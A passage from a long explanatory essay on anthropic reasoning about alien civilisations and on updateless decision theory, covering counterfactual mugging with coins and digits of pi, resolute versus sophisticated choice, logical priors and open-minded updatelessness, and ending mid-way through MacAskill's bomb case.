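Cook's SSA results contradict Hanson's conclusion even though both use the same kind of reasoning. Cook's prior allows for the possibility that only planets with short lifetimes like Earth's are habitable. If so, our date is fairly typical even without grabby aliens, so they aren't needed to explain it under SSA. When Cook instead assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, with broad priors for everything else, the credence that we are alone falls to 59 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if he uses only the evidence that we aren't inside a grabby civilisation's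 territory. Hanson and colleagues had already objected that ruling out long-lived planets assumes that advanced life needs conditions close to Earth's, when it might also arise on ocean worlds.

Cook also finds that their argument changes reference class. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating us as typical of civilisations on planets with Earth's lifetime, but call us early compared with civilisations on all planets. If the class includes only planets like Earth, we aren't especially early. If it includes all civilisations, and long-lived planets are habitable, our early date suggests that there were few hard steps, which makes that date less surprising.

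SIA reaches its near-certainty by another route. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, assumes that expanding civilisations appear at a rate *α* and all spread at the same fraction *v* of the speed of light. A higher rate means more civilisations at our stage, so SIA multiplies the prior by *α*. But people like us can arise only in space that nobody has taken, and the proportion still free falls exponentially as *α* rises. With a log-uniform prior, these effects confine *α* to about three powers of ten, and the probability that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth comes out as

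1 − *v*³.

At half the speed of light this is 87.5 per cent, and at 80 per cent of the speed of light it is about 49 per cent. The result barely depends on when life arises or how wide the prior is. Olson finds this suspicious and calls SIA the weakest part of his argument. A search that found nothing would lower *α*, but at half the speed of light his formula still implies that life eventually fills about 95 per cent of the universe.

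SIA removes the Doomsday shift but still supports a pessimistic view of humanity's future. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, count civilisations at our stage that see an empty sky. For a given rate of expanding civilisations, there are more civilisations at our stage if only a small fraction *q* of them ever expand. SIA therefore multiplies the prior for *q* by 1/*q*, which favours 1 per cent over 100 per cent by a hundred to one. Using FNC, Neal also draws a pessimistic conclusion about our future from the absence of aliens, but regards it as milder than the Doomsday argument's.

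### Which results depend on the theory

Results about Earth's own history depend least on which of these rules we use. Under any of them, life's early start on Earth is at most weak evidence that life begins easily, given that Earth has life by now. Cook's finding about contact also holds up. Even under SIA, the chance of observing or meeting a grabby civilisation in the next thousand years is negligible, provided that none is already visible.

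In Kipping's model, the evidence against life around red dwarfs depends on SSA or FIC. In Cook's model, SIA also counts against long-lived habitable planets, because such planets would produce more grabby civilisations and leave less room for us. Someone who accepts SIA but doubts that civilisations expand gets no evidence against life around red dwarfs from either model.

Estimates of how many planets have life or civilisations depend on the anthropic assumption used. Our existence is little evidence about these numbers under SSA and FIC, but under SIA and FNC it leads to the conclusion that life is common. In Cook's model, the credence that we are alone ranges from under 0.1 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, and the choice between SIA and SSA affects it far more than the choice among his three priors.

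## Counterfactual mugging with a coin

In counterfactual mugging, everyone agrees about what the evidence shows, and the dispute is over whether you should act on it. This differs from the disagreement among astronomers about SIA and SSA, which is over what their evidence shows.

A predictor that is always honest tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed heads. It asks you for $100 and explains that on tails it would have given you $1,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on heads. You will never meet it again, and you gain nothing by paying.

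If you could have committed yourself before the toss to paying on heads, the commitment would have been worth

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

Once you know the coin landed heads, paying loses you $100 and neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. You should therefore refuse under both CDT and EDT, but an updateless agent pays.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case with the sides of the coin reversed and a prize of $10,000, which makes the commitment worth $4,950. Nesov calls the predictor Omega. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you can't arrange beforehand to forfeit money to a third party if you refuse. He stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so you can't tell yourself that another version of you is collecting the prize. According to a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran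 had reported the same idea in 2007 and credited it to someone called Korff.

### UDT as a procedure

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the agent as a program, S, whose input is all its memories and observations and whose output is its action. In the simplest version, the designer gives S a list of programs that describe possible worlds, each with a fixed weight, and a utility for every complete history of those worlds. S also has a subroutine, which Wei Dai calls its "mathematical intuition", that estimates how each world would unfold if S returned a given output. S searches the possible outputs and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

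Wei Dai writes the mugging as a short world program that runs once for heads and once for tails, with a weight of 1/2 each. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the world program calls the agent's program, S, and takes the $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs the predictor instead of calling S. The predictor examines S and adds the prize if it predicts that S would give the money on heads. With a prize of $1,000, paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $1,100 on tails, an average of $550. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so S pays.

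The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable forecast is worth $5, so S should pay if doing so raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

S never removes the tails world or lowers its weight, even after receiving the input "heads". As with the urn of red and white balls, this usually doesn't affect what the agent does. A commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) objected that a blackjack player has no reason to think about the cards she drew in other universes. That is true unless something in those universes depends on how she would play her current hand.

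### From single outputs to whole policies

In the first version of the theory, now called UDT1, the agent searches for the best output for the input it has received. The UDT1 formula has the same form as McAllister's formula for the value of a policy, except that the probability of each history depends only on the agent's output for that one input instead of on the whole policy. In 2010, Wei Dai found a case that UDT1 may get wrong.

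Two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. Copy 1 sees the number 1, copy 2 sees the number 2, and each has to choose A or B. They get $10 each if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Under UDT1, copy 1 considers what would happen if it chose A. That depends on what copy 2 chooses, which UDT1 doesn't specify. Since both copies run the same program, copy 1 may expect copy 2 to match whatever it does. Both letters then seem worthless, and if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

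Wei Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, searches over whole policies:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies go through the same list in the same order, so they settle on the same policy, for example A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy uses its number only after that, to look up its own part. A designer could also make UDT1 succeed by giving it a mathematical intuition under which copy 2 is certain to choose B, but the designer would then have already chosen the policy for it.

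UDT1 can also fail when there is no tie to break. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong entry, describes an agent that sees how a coin landed and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets the money only if a simulation of it that saw the other side makes the same choice. If a UDT1 agent expects to choose $10 on tails, its best output on heads is also $10, and vice versa. It can therefore settle for $10, much as Beauty could get stuck pressing the worse of two buttons. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and takes $20. In the mugging, the agent has only one choice to make, so both versions pay.

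### Reasons to pay

If an agent would refuse to pay but can rewrite its own program, then before the toss it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. The LessWrong entry compares the agent that would refuse to a person who sets an early alarm in the evening and keeps pressing snooze in the morning.

Outside enforcement could solve the problem, but only for someone who hears about the game in time and can find a third party to hold her to her word. A person who carries out the best plan on her own doesn't need the third party, and she also benefits in games she didn't foresee.

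A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks you to imagine that the coin had landed on tails instead. The predictor tells you that you would have received the prize, but that it simulated you and you refused to pay. The commenter says you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means handing over the money when the predictor asks for it.

The case for paying looks stronger in a symmetrical version. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $1,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the other result. People who always pay are certain to gain $900, and people who always refuse get nothing. But an evidential decision theorist can pay here for an ordinary reason, because if she expects to act alike on heads and tails, paying is evidence that she will receive $1,000. Paying gives her no such evidence in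 the original case, so she can consistently refuse there and still pay in this version.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) derives UDT from a wider philosophical outlook in which there is no objective present moment, no self persists through time, a machine that works exactly as you do is no different from you in principle, and every outcome of a random event occurs somewhere. On this view, the predictor's forecast is another place where you make your choice. You therefore choose on tails as well as on heads, and the mugging becomes an ordinary bet at very good odds.

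The simulation argument from Newcomb's problem also applies here, under the same assumptions. A causal decision theorist who sees tails and gives credence 1/2 to being the predictor's simulation values paying at $450.

### Reasons to refuse

Without the simulation or the parallel universes, the payer has lost $100 in the only world that exists, and nobody is richer as a result. Everyone who refuses the predictor's request is $100 better off than everyone who agrees to it. This makes the case harder for defenders of UDT than Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. It is also harder than Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* gives the rescue a value of 10 and the payment a cost of 1, so a traveller who pays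 ends up with 9, while one left in the desert gets 0.

A defender of paying can answer that this comparison leaves out everyone whose coin landed tails. Counting both outcomes, players who would pay gain $450 on average. The refuser accepts that average, but she knows how her own coin landed. She may also wish she had committed to paying before the toss. She would have had a reason to commit then, but she denies that it is a reason to pay now.

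Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* used an everyday example to make paying seem natural. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your door selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you and it loses. Should you pay him back? Some readers said yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But unlike the predictor, Bob will still be your neighbour, and you may want similar favours from him in future. It is also unclear whether Bob, like the predictor, would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have paid him back. The feeling that you owe Bob the money may come from these differences, so it is weak evidence that you should pay the predictor.

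Other commenters proposed cases with higher stakes. In one, the predictor asks you to murder fifteen people, and would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. If the explanation is valuable enough, an updateless agent has to agree, just as it must sometimes accept a terrible loss when a nearly perfect predictor has made a mistake. One reply was that a person who seems to be in this situation has more likely gone insane than met an honest predictor. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't answer the question, because the case stipulates that the predictor is honest.

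### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this conflict, in which a person foresees that she will want to abandon a plan. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if starting afresh. Edward McClennen's 1990 book is a standard source for this view. A sophisticated chooser works backward from the last decision to predict what she will do, and considers only the plans she would carry out. A naive chooser adopts the best plan and then drops it.

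Suppose all three hear about the mugging the day before the toss, and the predictor forecasts what they will do rather than what they plan to do.

| | Plan before the toss | Act on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pay | refuse | $0 |
| Sophisticated | refuse | refuse | $0 |
| Resolute | pay | pay | $450 |

Only the naive chooser departs from her own plan. The sophisticated chooser knows that she will refuse on heads, so she never plans to pay. In this sense she is dynamically consistent, although she gets nothing. If offered a contract that would force her to pay, she would buy it for any price below $450. The LessWrong entry defines dynamic inconsistency to include this wish to commit, which makes her inconsistent too. The argument that refusing is inconsistent therefore depends on that definition, and a sophisticated chooser can ask why she should accept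 it.

UDT resembles resolute choice, but it also requires an agent to carry out plans that it would have made, even if it never made them. In Nesov's original case, you learn about the game and the coin's result together, so you never made a plan. If you are resolute only about plans you have actually made, you can keep your $100.

Schwarz defends the sophisticated chooser in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a reply to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In Ahmed's example, a transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 only if a reliable predictor has forecast that you would take the opaque box alone. After choosing one box or both, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25.

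| Your two choices | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When you come to the bet, you trust the predictor and bet "right". A causal decision theorist who foresees this and expects a forecast of one box takes one box and gets $125. Yet she knows that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have earned her $175.

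Schwarz doesn't think she has made a mistake. When she chooses between the boxes, she can't control how she will bet, and when she bets, she can no longer change which boxes she took. On this view, she should treat her choices at other times as she would treat another person's, so the $175 was never available to her. Ranking whole plans assumes that she controls all her choices at once, which she never does. The same reasoning supports refusing the mugger, since on heads she controls only whether she hands over $100. A resolute chooser will say that this underestimates people, who sometimes settle a later choice by deciding in advance. But even a resolute chooser can't claim to have settled a choice that she had never considered.

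Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered another defence in 2004, while discussing cases where standard decision theory leads people into disastrous series of choices. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. By this principle, the $450 that the refuser forgoes is no objection to her way of choosing. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. For example, the principle would make it very easy to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a causal decision theorist would gladly have bound herself to take one box before the predictor made its prediction.

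### Whether a theory recommends itself

A decision theory is self-recommending if it permits you to choose it when you use it to decide which decision theory to follow. Brian Skyrms discussed this idea in 1982, Meacham in 2010 and Richard Pettigrew in 2023. A theory can be dynamically consistent without being self-recommending. A sophisticated chooser who could pick any theory before the toss would pick one under which she pays. Her own theory therefore seems not to be self-recommending, though this may depend on exactly how we define sophisticated choice. UDT is self-recommending in this case.

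It isn't clear how much this counts against sophisticated choice, because any theory can fail the test in a world that rewards people for following a different one. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a being that kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". If you cared about your family, you would have a reason to give up UDT and choose by the alphabet. Defenders of UDT can reply that a test is fair only if the payoffs depend on what an agent does, or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. The mugging meets this condition, but someone who refuses to pay can object that it still rewards people for something they never did, and that the condition seems fair only to those who already think such rewards should guide action.

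An agent that rewrote itself for the reasons given earlier would not become fully updateless either. The LessWrong entry works out when agents would commit to paying, assuming that they give no credence to being a simulation. A causal decision theorist commits only before the predictor scans her, because after that her commitment can't affect the forecast. An evidential decision theorist commits at any time until she learns how the coin landed. So if the causal theorist rewrites herself today, she will pay predictors who scan her later but refuse those who already have. If the evidential theorist does the same, she will pay for any coin whose result she doesn't know when she rewrites herself. Neither has a reason to commit to paying for a coin that she already knows landed heads.

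### Whose prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 1/2 in the calculation comes from. In Nesov's version, there was never a time when you both believed in the game and gave heads a credence of 1/2. A defender of UDT can reply that you must once have given some tiny probability *ε* to meeting such a predictor, so the policy of paying was then worth $450 × *ε*, which is positive however small *ε* is. But this reply depends on which earlier time's credences you use, and UDT doesn't specify that. As a comment on *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "UDT can run on top of any prior".

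One candidate is the prior at birth or, for an AI, at the time its code was written. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an AI should do whatever its creator would have put in a giant table listing the best output for every possible input. Such an AI pays if its creator didn't know how the coin would land. If the creator already knew it had landed heads, the AI refuses. Other candidates are the prior you had when you adopted UDT and an idealised prior that contains no evidence.

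Suppose you were born in 1990 and adopted UDT in 2020. Three predictors now ask you for $100 that you would otherwise give to a charity. Each tossed a coin that landed heads. If its coin had landed tails, each would have given the charity $1,000 if it had forecast that you would pay on heads. The first predictor tossed its coin this morning. The second tossed its coin in 2010 and told you the result the same day. The third tossed its coin before you were born, and would have prevented your parents from meeting if the coin had landed tails.

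| When the predictor tossed the coin | Prior at birth | Prior on adopting UDT | Idealised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| This morning | pay | pay | pay |
| In 2010 | pay | refuse | pay |
| Before your birth | refuse | refuse | pay |

The prior at adoption fits the argument about rewriting yourself, because in 2020 you had nothing to gain by binding yourself over a coin whose result you knew. But it makes your obligations depend on when you read about decision theory. If you had adopted UDT in 2009, you would owe the second predictor $100. The prior at birth avoids this, but newborn babies have no credences about predictors, so someone has to invent them. In the table, that prior includes the fact that you exist, from which it follows that the third coin landed heads. With the idealised prior, you have to ignore even the evidence of your own existence and pay over the third coin, although you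 could be asked to pay only if it landed heads.

The choice of prior also matters for coins nobody has tossed yet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose its reward is $1,000, and you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $450 × (1 − *p*), compared with $1,000 × *p* for refusing. Paying is therefore the better policy only if *p* is below 9/29, about 31 per cent.

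Consider this morning's coin. If you knew nothing about predictors at birth and thought the two kinds equally likely, paying was worth $225 and refusing $500, so by that prior you should refuse. If by 2020 you had good evidence that nine in ten such predictors were like Omega, paying was worth $405 and refusing $100, so by the 2020 prior you should pay. The recommendations are reversed for the coin of 2010, where you should pay by the prior you had at birth and refuse by the one you had in 2020.

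One commenter replied that No-mega hardly matters once Omega is standing in front of you. An updateless agent can't use this argument, because No-mega's reward depends on how you would treat Omega even in worlds where Omega never appears. Another commenter added a MetaOmega that pays out only when No-mega wouldn't, which might cancel No-mega's influence. Whether it does depends on the prior probability of each of these beings.

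An idealised prior would have to supply those probabilities without any evidence about which predictors exist. One proposal is the universal prior, which favours simplicity, but nobody can compute it exactly. A comment on *Another attempt to explain UDT* points out that people who give heads and tails equal weight in the mugging are only guessing that the ideal prior would do so, since they see no reason for it to favour either side. They have to make that guess with their current brains and knowledge, while ignoring what they know about the coin. This is fairly easy for a coin toss, but much harder if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead.

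## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Before you know the digit, you give even and odd a credence of 1/2 each, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $450. The predictor then tells you that the digit is 8 and asks for the $100, and you confirm the digit on your computer.

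Unlike the result of the coin toss, the digit of pi could not have been different, so once you have calculated it, there is no possible world in which you collect the $1,000.

Researchers call uncertainty about such facts logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces it with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which the definition of pi determines but nobody has the computing power to find. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be equally certain of everything that follows from them.

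### What the predictor forecasts

Whether you should pay depends partly on how the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor simulates you sitting at your computer and asks the simulation for $100. The simulation correctly calculates that the digit is odd. You can win by paying only if you calculate that the digit is odd, because the simulation pays and you collect $1,000 if it is odd, and you refuse and lose nothing if it is even.

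Nesov's version of the puzzle blocks this trick. His predictor finds the part of your program that works out whether the digit is even, replaces its output with "even", and checks what the altered program does. If your program pays only when the digit is odd, the altered version refuses to pay, so you get no prize. In a simpler variant, the predictor works out what you would do if someone told you the digit was even and you couldn't check. That question has a definite answer, because a program can run on any input, true or false.

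Altering a program is harder if the agent does the calculation itself, since its knowledge of the digit may affect many parts of its reasoning. One commenter asked Nesov how the predictor would work out what you would do if 1 were an even number, and concluded that there is no objective answer and that the result depends on the predictor's program. An agent that knew this program could rewrite itself to get a favourable forecast.

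Logic alone doesn't determine what the agent would do if the digit had the other parity, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the digit is odd, you can prove both that the agent pays if the digit is even and that it refuses if the digit is even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that the predictor should use whichever proof is shorter. For a distant digit, that should be the proof that uses the agent's program, since the other has to work out the digit first. The rule fails for a fact as simple as 2 + 2 = 4, because a short proof shows that its denial is contradictory. But an agent would know such a fact from the start and would have had no reason to commit to a bet on it.

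### Whether to pay

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a program to play the game. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Making the program pay when asked amounts to accepting a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers the two equally likely, it accepts the bet and writes a program that pays when asked, despite having a proof that the digit is even.

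An agent that acts as it would have wanted a successor to act must therefore pay too. It needs a permanent logical prior, which is a set of weights on mathematical claims that it keeps even after refuting some of them. The post calls this conclusion startling because such an agent might make sacrifices for the sake of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

A commenter there tentatively argues for refusing to pay. UDT starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. When it makes a mathematical discovery, it learns what the collection contains, which changes the value of every strategy. The agent's first valuation of paying included a $1,000 prize only because it hadn't yet done the calculation, so it is unclear why that valuation should still bind it.

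Nesov replies to this kind of argument by treating the position of the digit as random. Suppose the predictor plays with 1,000 people and picks a different distant position for each. If all of them would pay, about 500 lose $100 and about 500 win $1,000. The winners receive their money in the actual world, so paying is profitable as a general policy for distant digits. This argument for paying is weaker for the first few digits of pi, which people know by heart. It is also weaker if the predictor only ever uses one digit, because then either everyone loses or everyone wins.

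### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Some people take a middle position, that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent pays when the predictor tosses a coin and refuses when the predictor uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated. One supporter argues that this agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly and still does well in the Newcomb-like problems it is likely to meet. It does badly in the pi game, but the supporter expects such games to be rare.

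Martín Soto, who has studied updateless agents, objects that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation. He cites W. V. Quine's argument that we can't cleanly separate truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on experience. The supporter replies that the agent's design can supply the line, because we can count whatever arrives through its input channel as an observation and whatever it works out internally as a calculation.

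This makes the rule definite, but decisions depend on where the designer put the boundary. Under the rule, you should pay if you read the 8 on a calculator on your desk, because that counts as an observation, but refuse if a surgeon has implanted the same calculator in your brain, because that counts as a calculation.

A puzzle by Nesov shows that the choice of boundary can lead to bad decisions. On a test, you must answer whether *Q* is even, where *Q* is a formula too complicated for you to work out. You give each answer a credence of 1/2 and type the formula into a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. It shows "even", so you write "even" on your answer sheet. The predictor now asks you to consider the case where the calculator showed "odd", and lets you decide what is written on the answer sheet in that case. *Q* is the same number in both cases, and you are 99 per cent sure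 that it is even. The puzzle is whether you should have the predictor write "even" on the other sheet too.

| *Q* is | Calculator shows | Prior probability | Copy the display | Write "even" on both sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 49.5% | right | right |
| even | odd | 0.5% | wrong | right |
| odd | odd | 49.5% | right | wrong |
| odd | even | 0.5% | wrong | wrong |

Copying the display is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for writing "even" on both sheets, so an updateless agent has the predictor write "odd" on the other sheet. If you had done the sum in your head with the same error rate, under the middle position you would update on the result and write "even" on both, which is the worse policy judged by the prior.

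In a stronger version, you get "even" from a method that is wrong once in a trillion times, while the other you has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten and shows "odd". The updateless answer still follows the old calculator. The same applies if you have proved that *Q* is even, since your proof might contain a mistake.

This result depends on the predictor visiting only people who saw "even". One commenter considered a predictor that visits a test-taker at random and copies her calculator's answer onto everyone's sheet. All the sheets are then right with probability 0.99, so this does as well as letting each person copy the answer from their own calculator.

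### Learning and coordination

Soto describes a trade-off that applies to every fact an agent might learn. An agent whose actions can depend on the fact gets the value of the information, but gives up coordination with its counterfactual selves, the versions of it that would have found a different answer.

Suppose you might face either the pi game or a quiz that pays $200 if you correctly say whether the digit is even. By your credences before the calculation, the possible policies are worth:

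| | Pi game | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Use the digit in both | $0 | $200 |
| Ignore the digit in both | $450 | $100 |
| Ignore it in the pi game, use it in the quiz | $450 | $200 |

The third policy avoids the trade-off, but only if you know in advance which games you might face. Soto argues that agents usually don't know which situations they will meet, or even which facts they might learn.

You could get the same result without any foresight by learning everything and then deciding what to use, but only if that decision is itself updateless. Suppose you calculate that the digit is even and then ask whether to use this fact in the pi game. If you answer with everything you now know, you see that ignoring the fact costs you $100 and gains you nothing, so you use it and refuse to pay. A predictor that foresees this would have given you nothing if the digit had been odd. To avoid this, your decision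 about what to use must not depend on the digit. Such a decision follows a rule that you could have chosen without the calculation, which makes it updateless.

Yudkowsky objects to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says his trade-off is about whether an agent's actions should depend on a fact, regardless of what the agent knows. Agents with different priors will answer that question differently, and he thinks no rule can settle it for all of them.

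Yudkowsky's answer works well for a coin, because an agent can plan for heads and tails before it looks. It is harder to apply to mathematics, because an agent with limited computing power has to calculate to compare its policies, and those calculations may reveal the facts it wanted to plan for.

### Logical priors and logical inductors

One approach is to build a prior that gives weight to mathematical claims that may turn out to be false. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to do this by grading theories that assign true or false to every statement but may contradict themselves. A theory's quality is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test, so only consistent theories have quality 1. A statement gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. The attempt ran into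 trouble with the pi game because the predictor still has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different.

Logical inductors, which Yuan's essay introduces, are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. We can think of these probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For a distant digit of pi, the price of "this digit is odd" should stay near 1/2 until the inductor has had time to work out the digit, and then move to 0 or 1.

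Demski and Soto built a framework in which an agent uses a logical inductor to learn mathematics while it makes decisions. They hoped to reconcile learning with coordination. Soto says the framework instead made the trade-off between the two look more fundamental, and that what the agent should update on remained a free parameter.

An agent that chooses its policy using the inductor's first-day prices pays in the pi game, but it also relies on poor estimates of everything else. An agent that uses the latest prices has better estimates but refuses to pay. The inductor doesn't determine which prices the agent should use.

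### Observations that nobody planned for

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it. A complete plan quickly becomes too large to write down, because it needs an action for every combination of observations, and thirty yes-or-no observations have more than a billion combinations. An agent also can't list every idea that might occur to it while it thinks.

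UDT1.01 is a method for using unplanned observations while keeping the advantages of a plan. It is meant to do at least as well as any commitment that depends only on plannable information. Part of the *UDT1.01* sequence discusses when an agent should defer to its past self and when it should trust its present self, which has information the past self had no plan for.

Soto reports that Diffractor has results suggesting that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results depend on the assumption that not too many facts are harmful to learn. Theories of learning often make a similar assumption about actions, because an agent can't safely learn by trial and error if many actions have irreversible bad effects. The assumption about facts may be reasonable for an agent studying nature, but it is less clear that it holds when other agents can reward or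 punish an agent for letting its actions depend on what it knows.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also have failed to think of a possibility when it formed its prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new hypothesis, then use the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. They are partly concerned that an early AI might rush into a commitment before thinking of something important.

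Suppose you have considered only the ordinary predictor, Omega, and therefore plan to pay. Later you think of No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse Omega, and you judge that you should have thought the two equally likely. Refusing is the better policy under this revised prior, so you switch to it. You have not updated on the digit, and your calculation still gives it a 50% chance of being odd. If you had learned only that the digit was even, you would still pay, because you had already considered that possibility.

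In a comment on a later essay, one of the original proposers adds that an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting philosophically on how to choose priors. This makes the proposal much less definite, because reflection might convince the agent that a good prior gives no weight to false mathematical claims, and it would then refuse to pay in the digit-of-pi case.

Soto thinks open-mindedness leaves his trade-off in place and only helps an agent choose which partial commitments to make. A defender replies that if an agent knows of a specific reason why its open-minded policy might do harm, stopping can be part of the policy. If the agent knows of no such reason, assuming that the policy is harmful would be arbitrary.

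### The same digit every week

In an example from Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the predictor comes back every week forever, using the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed the other way, you would have received the prize every week in which the predictor forecast that you would pay. By the original prior, paying is as good a policy in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if the predictor uses the same digit of pi every week instead of a coin toss.

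He argues that UDT can fail to learn even which problem it faces. Suppose its prior assigns probability 1/2 to a world where lizards reward any agent that would refuse to pay on Earth. If the reward is large enough, the agent will always refuse on Earth, however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds like this one.

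Demski describes one possible remedy, a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT with a prior that already includes some of its evidence and eventually includes each piece. For example, it could always plan with the credences it had a year ago. It would then pay if the coin was tossed this morning, but after a year it would stop paying for that toss. If it faced a new coin each week, it would keep paying.

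This agent is no longer dynamically consistent. Before the first toss, it would want its later self to keep paying forever, because by its credences at that time each week of refusal loses $450 in expectation. Demski raises this objection himself in a dialogue, and replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that nobody knows exactly which prior they should endorse. If engineers were building an AI to act on the human prior and had narrowed it to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was correct instead of planning forever with a mixture of both.

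In the same dialogue, he points out that nobody had proved that UDT agents would choose to stay as they are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. These results are about whether an agent keeps its way of deciding, so they don't settle whether its prior was worth keeping. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong entry that Demski edited in May 2026, still describes UDT as failing to learn in some senses.

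### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) also considers replacing the fixed prior with a bargain between the hypotheses that make it up. If the hypotheses can't agree, the agent acts on all its evidence. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, a standard rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

If "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses, a single pi game allows no trade that benefits both. Paying loses $100 under "even" and gains $1,000 under "odd", and nothing makes up for the loss under "even". Now add a second predictor that reverses the game, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and giving $1,000 if it is even. A policy of paying both predictors gains $900 under either hypothesis, compared with refusing both, so both benefit from the trade. This argument doesn't support making large sacrifices on Earth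 for a lizard world that gives nothing back.

The rule fails if two of the hypotheses are opposed, so that any policy that does better than the fallback under one does worse under the other. No policy then beats the fallback under every hypothesis, and *Geometric UDT* becomes indifferent between the fallback and policies that do better under some hypotheses and worse under none. The post suggests that this can probably be improved. A broad prior is likely to contain many opposed pairs, so the rule would need that improvement before it could handle the priors that Demski thinks a learning agent needs.

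## The bomb in the box

In both versions of counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent loses only $100. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), describes a case where an agent who reasons similarly dies as a result.

Two open boxes are in front of you, and you must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to forecast your choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she forecast that you would take the right one, and otherwise she left it empty. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says she forecast that you would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your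 actions again.

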